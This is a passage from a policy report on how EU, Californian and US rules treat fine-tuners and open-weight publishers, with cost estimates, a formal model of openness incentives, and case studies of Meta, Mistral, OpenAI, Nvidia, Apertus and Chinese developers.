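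Companies can also use more compute to fine-tune a larger base model without becoming a provider. On the same assumption, a company could train Kimi K3 further with up to 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP before it became a provider, over three times the limit for Kimi K2.5. Cursor's training for Composer 2 would have exceeded even the higher limit.

The largest American developers reveal less. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It may be that nobody has trained a much larger model since, but it is equally possible that companies no longer publish enough information to tell.

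AI companies' total computing power has grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A shortage of chips therefore held the companies back less than in early 2025. The computing and spending totals include serving customers, experiments and reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much went into pretraining.

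### Cost, free base models and reinforcement learning

The cost of computation alone doesn't explain why Cursor started from Kimi K2.5. At Pistillo and Villalobos' price of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, repeating Moonshot's pretraining would have cost about $6 million, while Cursor's own training for Composer 2 cost about $17 million. Cursor was also in talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $50 billion.

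The larger saving probably came from the work around the final run, which Moonshot had already done. It had collected and cleaned 30 trillion tokens, designed the model and paid for the experiments that failed. Such work can be expensive. In the Thomson project, the final run accounted for only about 1% of the programme's $40 million. These costs are also far larger than the published estimates of compliance costs, most of which are around €1 million or less per model.

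A free base model is worth more when it is close to the best available. Chen and colleagues consider the one Thomson Reuters started from broadly comparable to the leading models of November 2025, and they report that the retrained version outperformed several flagship models from the first half of 2026 on many tasks. Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, at $0.44 per task in its faster mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. A company that can get this close to the leaders by fine-tuning has a strong reason to do so even if the law treats pretraining and fine-tuning alike.

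Advances in reinforcement learning also made fine-tuning more attractive. Cursor found that reinforcement learning raised both Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts at the same task. The higher best score suggests that the method can add new ability, though some researchers think it mainly makes a model more consistent at things it can already do. If it can add ability, a company that fine-tunes a model depends less on the original pretraining.

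But Cursor's results don't suggest that reinforcement learning has replaced pretraining. Cursor used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for the first Composer, and the score on its internal benchmark rose from 38.0 to 44.2. For Composer 2 it added continued pretraining, and the score rose to 61.3. Other changes contributed to that increase, so Cursor also ran a more controlled experiment on a smaller Qwen model. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after continued pretraining also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. This gives a company with enough chips a technical reason to do more pretraining, as Cursor went on to do.

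All of these cases involve companies that trained a model and chose to describe it. Small laboratories are the most likely to change their plans because of compliance costs, but a laboratory that drops a pretraining run and fine-tunes instead has no reason to publish a report on the model it didn't train. Interviews or confidential surveys would reveal more of those decisions than counting released models.

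## How do these rules treat a developer that publishes its weights?

Companies such as Cursor and Thomson Reuters fine-tune published models, so a law that discourages publication affects them as well as the publishers. The EU and the US government mostly treat publishers more lightly than developers that keep their weights private. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have been much harder on publishers, but the governor vetoed it.

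### Why the same duty can cost a publisher more

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. The think tank Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this unprecedented. The public could be cut off because customers reached the models through services that Anthropic could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights, people all over the world would have kept their copies. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of their models once they publish the weights, and that export controls then work only at particular chokepoints.

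Monitoring is also harder for a developer that publishes its weights, because it can't see what happens on other people's machines. A company that sells access through an API can look for signs of misuse, block a customer and quickly add a safeguard. If a law requires both to report serious incidents, the API company can search its own logs, but the open-weight developer has to wait until somebody tells it about them.

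Testing can cost a publisher more too. A closed developer can test its model with the safeguards in place, because customers can't easily remove them. A publisher has to expect that someone will remove them, since the experiments Williams and colleagues cite show how cheaply fine-tuning removes safety training. To learn what people could do with the released model, the publisher needs to test a version without safeguards, and perhaps fine-tune it for dangerous tasks.

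The same compliance cost is a greater burden on a developer that expects less revenue. If compliance costs €1 million, a developer that expects to earn €20 million by selling access loses 5% of that, while a publisher that expects €1.5 million from consulting and paid hosting loses two-thirds. A publisher that expects €0.8 million would lose money, so it drops the project. As with pretraining and fine-tuning, a cost that is the same for open and closed models gives developers no reason to switch between them, but it can stop a model with little expected revenue from being released. Only the additional costs of publishing, such as the tests without safeguards, encourage developers to keep the weights private.

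A few duties are lighter for developers that publish their weights. They have to protect the weights from theft only until the release, because after that anyone can download them. The EU's code of practice also waives its security measures for models less capable than one that is already available for download. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, so the developer gets some testing for free.

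### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.

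These duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and most fine-tuned versions, whoever made them. The bill drew its line for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Above the line, the fine-tuned version was a new covered model and the fine-tuner was its developer. Below it, the fine-tuner had no duties, and the version still counted as a derivative of the original. Take a published model that had used 2 × 10^26 operations, with costs based on Pistillo and Villalobos' price of about $100 million per 10^26:

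| Fine-tuning compute | Approximate cost | Status of the result | Who had to consider its risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $10,000 | Derivative | Original developer |
| 10^24 | $1 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| 2.9 × 10^25 | $29 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | New covered model | Fine-tuner |

The bill's high threshold protected small fine-tuners but left more responsibility with the publisher. Even if someone else spent $29 million modifying the model, the publisher would still have had to take reasonable care beforehand that the result wouldn't cause a catastrophe. A lower threshold would have relieved the publisher at a smaller amount of spending, but it would have put far more companies under the bill. The EU's one-third rule avoids this trade-off because, for most modified versions, nobody is responsible for the change as a model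 provider.

Meta, then the best-known American publisher of large models, told Wiener that no developer could release an open model under the bill without taking on an untenable legal risk. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the threat of a shutdown would make programmers reluctant to build on open models, and that academic research, which depends on such models, would suffer. Another critic, Andrew Ng, wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful applications instead of the underlying technology, much as they would hold the maker of a dangerous machine responsible rather than the maker of its motor.

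Wiener changed the bill several times in response. One change narrowed the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, which excluded copies on other people's computers. Later amendments limited how much fine-tuning a model could have had and still count as a derivative. In August 2024, the $10 million condition was added so that start-ups working with open models could be sure the bill didn't cover them. The August changes also replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", and removed criminal penalties for false statements to the regulator.

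Supporters answered the remaining objections by saying that the duty did not require a guarantee, that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, and that the cost condition exempted all but a few companies. They were right that the bill would cover few companies. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open-weight model of the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the usual formula, less than half the bill's threshold.

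The amendments removed the impossible duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control, but left the difficult duty to guard against harm from modified versions. If a model could help make a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed, a closed developer could perhaps have released it lawfully with strong protections. A developer that published the weights probably couldn't have, because a version without those protections was foreseeable and cheap to make. Supporters of the bill would say it was meant to have this effect, since such a model is more dangerous when its weights are public. For an ordinary model without such abilities, the publisher would mainly have needed good tests showing that the risk was low.

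Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering where they were used, and so could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The veto is therefore little evidence of whether the arguments over open weights were correct. SB 53, which California passed a year later, contains neither the shutdown duty nor the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

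### What the EU excuses, and for whom

The AI Act reduces the duties of a developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. According to the European Commission, the exemption removes three of a provider's five basic duties but keeps the two that concern copyright and training data:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
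|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The rationale for the exemption is that publishing a model already gives outsiders much of the information in the documentation the Act waives. That is true of the architecture and weights, but a developer can publish those and keep its training data and methods private, which the waived documentation would also cover. The training summary provides only some of this missing information.

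The exemption from appointing a representative matters most to developers outside Europe. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. Without the exemption, a Chinese laboratory that uploaded even a small model to a public hub would have to appoint a representative in the EU. Kimi K3's developer probably can't use the exemption for that model, because its estimated compute is above the threshold for systemic risk.

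A developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model. Under the Act's preamble, this can include charging for the model itself, charging for technical support, or using personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. Transactions between very small companies don't count, nor does simply putting a model in an open repository. The Commission's guidelines allow optional paid services as long as everyone can still use the model freely without them.

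The ban on monetisation makes the exemption least useful to the publishers that could most easily afford the paperwork. That seems fair, but the ban also penalises one way of funding an open model. Suppose a laboratory could earn €2 million a year from a commercial licence while letting everyone else use the weights free. It would have to give up that income to qualify for the exemption. The Future Society's old estimate for documentation and quality management was €360,000 per model, so the laboratory would do better to keep the licence and write the documents. The exemption therefore rewards developers that had already decided to give their models away, but gives others little reason to start.

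Open-source models also lose their exemption at 10^25 FLOP, so crossing that threshold raises compliance costs more for a publisher than for a closed developer. On The Future Society's figures, a model at that level costs about €0.98 million to bring into compliance. A closed developer would already be paying roughly €0.36 million of this for a smaller model, so crossing the threshold adds €0.62 million. A publisher that had avoided the whole €0.36 million would face an increase of €0.98 million. This comparison is approximate because it assumes that open-source models escape all the documentation costs. The larger increase may give publishers more reason than closed developers to stop training just short of the threshold, or to try to make money from a model above it.

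### The American export rule of 2025

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that controlled exports of some closed models' weights but did not control published weights. The rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, is described in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). It mostly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In many cases a company would have needed a licence to send those weights to another country, for instance to run the model in a foreign data centre.

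A developer might therefore have needed a licence to share its weights with one partner abroad, but not to publish them for anyone to download. American export law often treats published material this way, because controlling the transfer of something that anyone can already download achieves very little. The government also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time.

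Under the rule, a developer could avoid applying for export licences by publishing its weights, but hardly any company would give away a model that had cost around $100 million to train for that reason alone, particularly when it could keep the weights in the United States and sell access to foreign customers from there. The rule would have had more effect on a company that was undecided about publishing and wanted to run its model on computers in several countries.

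In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration said that it would rescind it. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that the administration promised a replacement without saying what form it would take.

### The 2026 order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells security agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it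 to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention open weights, and it states that nothing in the section containing these measures authorises compulsory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models.

Officials showed the framework containing the exemption to selected companies on 4 August. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes the same account of the exemption to three people familiar with the policy. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as an exemption for American companies' models. The framework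 doesn't cover Chinese open-weight models either, because it relies on companies that want to cooperate with the US government.

In the earlier example, a model earns €120 million in the year before a better one replaces it. A 30-day delay would cost its developer about €10 million, far more than the EU's paperwork. The company would also have to limit its own employees' access during the review, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. The delay could be longer than 30 days, because the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners and the public release may come later. It could also be shorter if the government finishes early or the company does other work in the meantime. Even so, publishing the weights just to get the exemption would make no sense for this company, because it would give up most of the €120 million to save about €10 million.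 The exemption is more likely to matter to a developer that was already inclined to publish and would earn most of its money in other ways.

A voluntary review can push companies towards publication only if they feel unable to refuse the review. The Center for American Progress argues that they do feel this way, and calls the framework a de facto licensing system. It cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request instead of launching it broadly. The government reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. These events preceded the framework, but they give companies good reason to take the government's next request seriously.

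The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that exempt models might face review if their abilities increased sharply. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. A company deciding now whether to publish a model next year therefore has only second-hand accounts of the exemption.

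### A model of how open a developer chooses to be

Developers can choose from many degrees of openness, so a law that rewards openness has to define how much is enough. The EU's threshold is published weights and a permissive licence. A governance framework from Singapore sets a stricter standard for calling a model open source, under which the developer should provide all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it.

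*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the source of the openness game mentioned in earlier sections, models the effects of such a line. It places each model on a scale ω from 0 to 1, where a model at 0 is not released, one just above 0 is closed, and one at 1 is fully public with no restrictions on use. The regulator sets a threshold on this scale, and a developer below it faces a penalty, which can be a fine or the cost of duties from which open models are exempt.

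The generalist starts with a base model of a given performance and chooses how open to make it. A specialist then fine-tunes it. The generalist's payoff is:

payoff = (ε × ω + δ × (1 − ω)) × final performance − costs

Here δ is its share of the revenue from a closed model, and ε is what it gains from openness, such as a better reputation. Opening up replaces the first kind of income with the second. The costs are:

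costs = starting performance × ω + c × final performance × (1 − ω) + penalty if below the threshold

The first term is the cost of documenting and releasing an open model and managing its safety risks, which rises with both openness and performance. The second is the cost of running the model for customers. This falls as the model becomes more open, because users run their own copies. The specialist finds a more open model cheaper to improve, and brings it to:

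final performance = starting performance + ω × (1 − δ × (1 − ω) − c × ω) / 2

The following numbers are a new calculation from these formulas, with δ fixed at 0.5. The values ε = 0.1 and c = 0.05 come from one of the paper's examples. The regulator's threshold for an open model is 0.3.

| Starting performance | Payoff if closed, before any penalty | Payoff at openness of 0.3 | Penalty needed to make the developer open up | Penalty as a share of the closed payoff |
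|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.055 | 0.170 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.078 | 0.372 | 83% |
| 5 | 2.250 | 0.258 | 1.992 | 89% |

In each row, a developer that faces a larger penalty opens its model to exactly 0.3. Opening it further would cost more without avoiding any more of the penalty. If the penalty is smaller, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. It wouldn't open the model only partway, because at 0.2 it would bear most of the costs of openness and still pay the full penalty.

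A very weak model can be different. If its starting performance is 0.05, the developer chooses an openness of about 0.5 without any rule, because almost nobody would pay for the model as it is and the specialist's improvements are worth more than the lost fees. If the regulator set the threshold at 0.6, a penalty of just over 0.001 would be enough to make the developer meet it. An exemption works best in this situation, where a developer is already fairly open and needs to drop a licence restriction or publish one more document.

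Strong models stay closed because the specialist adds about 0.095 to a model's performance wherever it starts, while the costs of opening up grow with starting performance. That gain nearly doubles the performance of the model that starts at 0.1 but adds less than 10% to the one that starts at 1. At a stricter threshold of 0.6, the last three developers in the table would lose money by complying. They would pay the penalty instead, unless it exceeded their whole closed payoff, in which case they would withdraw the model. Qiu and colleagues warn that a high threshold can cost developers money without making any model more open, and that an extreme one can drive them from the market.

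The penalties needed depend heavily on the assumed cost of release. For the model that starts at 1, publishing at 0.3 costs 0.30, which is most of the 0.372 that the penalty has to outweigh. If publication were free, a penalty of 0.072 would be enough. In reality, uploading the weights costs almost nothing, and what a careful publisher spends on documents and safety work depends on the law and its own standards. Without this cost, the ranking would stay the same, since publishing a stronger model also gives up more revenue, but the penalties needed would be far lower.

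A penalty can even leave the publisher better off. Qiu and colleagues give an example with a starting performance of 0.1, in which the two companies bargain over their shares:

| | No regulation | Threshold of 0.6 and penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Almost 0 | 0.6 |
| Generalist's share of closed revenue | 53% | 97% |
| Final performance | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Generalist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
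| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

Without the rule, the specialist would do badly to accept a 97% share for the generalist, because the generalist would then keep the model closed and take nearly all the money. With the penalty, the generalist does better by opening the model even at that share, so the specialist can rely on the model being open. This works only for weak models. When Qiu and colleagues raise the starting performance to 1, a well-chosen rule can still help the specialist, but it leaves the generalist worse off.

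The paper also gives a general formula for the penalty at which a developer would publish its weights, but the formula assumes that the specialist does the same amount of work on an open model as on a closed one. In the example above, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.195, although 0.05 is enough. Comparing the developer's payoffs directly, as in the first table, avoids this problem.

To check their predictions, Qiu and colleagues compared 15 models and found that developers generally kept more components of the better ones private. They also report that closed models led each generation on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The evidence is mixed. Many of the most open models were small research projects that nobody expected to sell, and they classed Gemma 2 and two Qwen models as closed although anyone could download them. By the end of 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.2%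 on MMLU, against 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out six months earlier. Their game doesn't include rival developers, so it can't explain why a company would publish a strong model to take customers from a competitor.

If the EU's exemption is meant to get strong models published, the game suggests that it is badly placed. Developers of stronger models would need a larger reward for publishing them, but the EU removes the reward altogether at 10^25 FLOP. However, lawmakers may not want the strongest models published.

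### Should publishers be exempt?

The main argument against exempting open-weight models is that nobody can reverse their release. If a test finds a dangerous ability in a closed model a week after launch, the developer can shut the model down. A developer that publishes its weights can't, so advance testing is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. The American framework reportedly favors advance testing for closed models instead. Anyone, including the government, can test an open model once it is released, but if they find a dangerous ability then, people can only prepare for it.

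The EU's exemption is less open to this objection because it never covers models with systemic risk. It mostly waives documentation requirements for models that the law presumes to be less dangerous. The exemption is weakest when that presumption is wrong. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, but if its weights are already public, the new duties can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

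Defenders of the American exemption can point out that open models have trailed the best closed ones. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking abilities. If the government tests the closed models first, it learns roughly what models anyone can download will be able to do half a year later, and can use the time to fix vulnerable software. The argument gets weaker as the gap shrinks. It also assumes that open models have no dangerous abilities that the leading closed models lack, which may not be true of a model trained for a special purpose.

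Exemptions also affect competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. But including American open models in the framework would have slowed their developers down without placing any duties on Chinese rivals such as Moonshot or Alibaba. To restrict Chinese models, the government would need other tools, such as the limits on hosting them that it considered in 2025.

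Smaller and open-source laboratories have the opposite fear, that a framework written in conversations with a few dominant companies could entrench closed models even though it exempts open ones, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A bank or hospital may see a closed model that has passed a government review as safer than an open model that was never eligible for one. If so, an exempt publisher saves the cost of the review but may lose business because it has no result to show customers.

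A narrower exemption could address some of these objections. Lawmakers could excuse publishers from paperwork and from duties they can't carry out, such as recalling copies, while still requiring tests before release for models above a certain level of ability. Most publishers wouldn't need to run the tests because their models would fall below that level. The few with the strongest models would face a real delay, and some might sell access instead of publishing the weights.

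## What have publishers of open-weight models done under these rules?

Most of the large publishers of open-weight models have kept publishing them since their EU duties began in August 2025. Meta has changed its approach the most. It withheld some models from Europe in 2024, refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, and decided in 2026 to keep its most powerful models closed everywhere. It gave a different reason each time, and only the refusal to sign was clearly about the AI Act.

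### The models Meta withheld from Europe

In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its dispute at the time was over the GDPR, not the AI Act, which was about to enter into force. The Irish data protection regulator had asked Meta to delay training on public posts by European Facebook and Instagram users, and Meta had paused its plans. Meta still intended to release the models in the UK, which has nearly the same data protection law, and said it did not face the same uncertainty there. Its complaint was therefore mostly about how EU regulators would apply privacy law.

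Meta's releases that year support this reading. In July it published Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model, in Europe, although training it had taken almost four times the compute set as the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Two months later it withheld from Europe the Llama 3.2 models that could process images. The smaller of these had 11 billion parameters and was built on a text model that took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain, about a fourteenth of the threshold. If Meta had been trying to avoid the Act's heaviest duties, it would have withheld the 405B model and published the smaller one.

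The Llama 3.2 licence grants no rights to the multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there, though they may use products others have built with them. Meta kept this clause for Llama 4 in April 2025. Since every Llama 4 model is multimodal, EU companies could not lawfully fine-tune any of them, while an American competitor could fine-tune one and sell the result in the EU. It isn't clear who would then be the model's provider under the AI Act. The Commission transfers the original developer's duties to the product's maker only if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, and Meta's licence excludes EU companies but not EU customers.

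This is the best-documented case of regulation reducing the supply of base models to fine-tuners. It concerns pretraining, because Meta wanted the posts as training data, but privacy law applies to anyone who trains on personal data. The case therefore doesn't show what happens when a law puts heavier duties on pretraining than on fine-tuning.

### The code of practice

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. He predicted that the code would "throttle" the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe.

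Kaplan's statement was a forecast and did not announce the withdrawal of any model. Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing to sign the code. It later signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary.

### Meta's open and closed models in 2026

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy, and The Decoder describes Muse Spark as Meta's first AI model without open weights.

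Meta resumed publishing open-weight models on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell it. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) considers this an improvement on the old Llama licences. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay on the day of the release criticising American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs".

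According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Meta still planned in early September to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of the stronger version 1.3. On 12 October it launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would generally keep its strongest models closed, citing "both safety and capabilities".

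Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, writes that the AI Act's open-source exemption is built around this kind of split between open weaker models and closed frontier ones, because it covers open models only if they don't pose systemic risk. But Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, because the Commission requires that everyone can use an exempt model for free. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" can use the model for free.

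The model may also be above the compute threshold. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 40 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^13

Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on about that many tokens. Muse Glimmer would need to be trained on at least 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it probably does qualify for the exemption. The exemption could have influenced Meta's choice of licence for Muse Glimmer, but it doesn't explain well why Meta published Muse Spark Open and kept Muse Wonder closed.

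Wang did not mention any law in his explanation. "Capabilities" could refer to danger or to commercial value, and Meta has reason to care about both. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public. It had also just told customers that Muse Wonder had reached the frontier, and a company with a leading model can charge for access. Five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

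| Date | Meta's decision | Reason Meta gave | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | Withheld multimodal Llama models from the EU | Unpredictable regulation | Mainly privacy law |
| April 2025 | Excluded EU companies from the Llama 4 licence | None in the licence | Unclear, but probably privacy law |
| July 2025 | Refused to sign the EU's code of practice | Legal uncertainty and measures beyond the Act | AI Act |
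| October 2026 | Published Muse Spark Open but kept Muse Wonder closed | Safety and capabilities | None |

### Mistral, OpenAI and Nvidia

The French company Mistral signed the code of practice that Meta refused, although its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that month in asking for a two-year pause in the rules. In December 2025, four months after the duties began, it published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0. That model has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token. Mistral keeps some other models closed and sells access to them, but it started doing this in December 2023, before the AI Act became law. Its mix of open and closed models therefore looks like a way of earning money, and the Act doesn't seem to have changed it much.

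On 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties took effect, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that it could not take the weights back once they were public. It also fine-tuned the larger model for biology and hacking to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and concluded that even this version stayed below the "high" level in its own risk framework. No law required that test, but such extra work makes careful publication more expensive than selling access.

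Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and did not publish its weights. Constantin describes the same split at Meta, though in OpenAI's case the open model's licence does fit the EU's exemption. But OpenAI earns most of its money by selling access to its best models, so it would have had a strong reason to keep GPT-5 closed even without the AI Act.

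Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to publish, because it sells the chips that people need to run models themselves. In April 2025 it published Llama Nemotron Ultra, which it had made by compressing and retraining Llama 3.1 405B. In December it began publishing the Nemotron 3 models, which it pretrained itself, and much of their training data. Nvidia had pretrained models before, so this wasn't a switch from fine-tuning to pretraining. The company was not among the code's first signatories, but it continued to publish.

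### Apertus, a model built for the rules

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published the open-weight model Apertus in September 2025. They designed it to meet Swiss data protection and copyright law and the AI Act's transparency duties. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so training the larger one took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as in this report's worked example.

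The developers trained only on public data. They also removed pages that earlier crawls had collected from websites whose owners now tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and what others need to reconstruct the dataset, along with a summary of the training data for the AI Act.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by members of the same team, measured how respecting these opt-outs affects model performance. Smaller models trained with and without the excluded pages showed almost no difference in general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers harmed performance in specialist fields such as biomedicine. Respecting opt-outs therefore need not make pretraining a general model much less worthwhile.

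Apertus shows that a team can pretrain and publish a fairly large model while following the EU's rules. It is weaker evidence of what companies would do, because public institutions paid for it and it doesn't need to earn back its costs.

### The main Chinese publishers

No Chinese company was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the code of practice in August 2025. A year later, about 190 organisations had signed the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Huxiu reports that the large Chinese model developers hadn't signed that code either, and that the only Chinese company listed was the computer maker Lenovo. Both codes are voluntary, so a missing signature isn't evidence that a company is breaking the law.

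In the Huxiu commentary, Zhang Ying suggests that Chinese developers face a risk whether or not they sign. If they sign and promote their models heavily in Europe, the Chinese government may respond by restricting exports of weights. If they don't sign, EU regulators may examine each of them individually. This is Zhang's guess about their motives, and the article also exaggerates their obligations. It equates the threshold of 10^25 FLOP with about 70 billion parameters, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus is well below that threshold.

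Chinese companies have continued to publish open-weight models. Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained the power to fine it. According to *Open weights, open questions*, from the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, the licence lets anyone download, run and fine-tune the model, but large consumer products must credit it and companies with high revenue need a separate agreement before they resell access. Those limits would probably disqualify the model from the EU's open-source exemption even if it were below the compute threshold.

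Tencent has gone further and excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. Tencent doesn't give a reason in the licences. As with Meta, privacy law is at least as plausible a cause as AI regulation. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to block the chatbot of another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, though Italian companies could still download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own machines.

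China doesn't appear to have a general limit on publishing weights, since its rules for generative AI apply to public services. However, Huxiu reports that the government is considering restrictions on exports of advanced models. Such restrictions would affect fine-tuners everywhere, but they would be unrelated to duties on pretraining. A Chinese company that runs its model on a European cloud service for European customers may already need to check whether China's rules on exporting technology and data apply.

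### The July 2026 letter

The dispute over Chinese models prompted the industry's largest joint statement on open weights. In July 2026, soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a White House official accused the company of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denied this. The Treasury secretary threatened sanctions, and the press reported that officials were again considering a ban on Chinese models. On 22 July, nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump opposing the ban.

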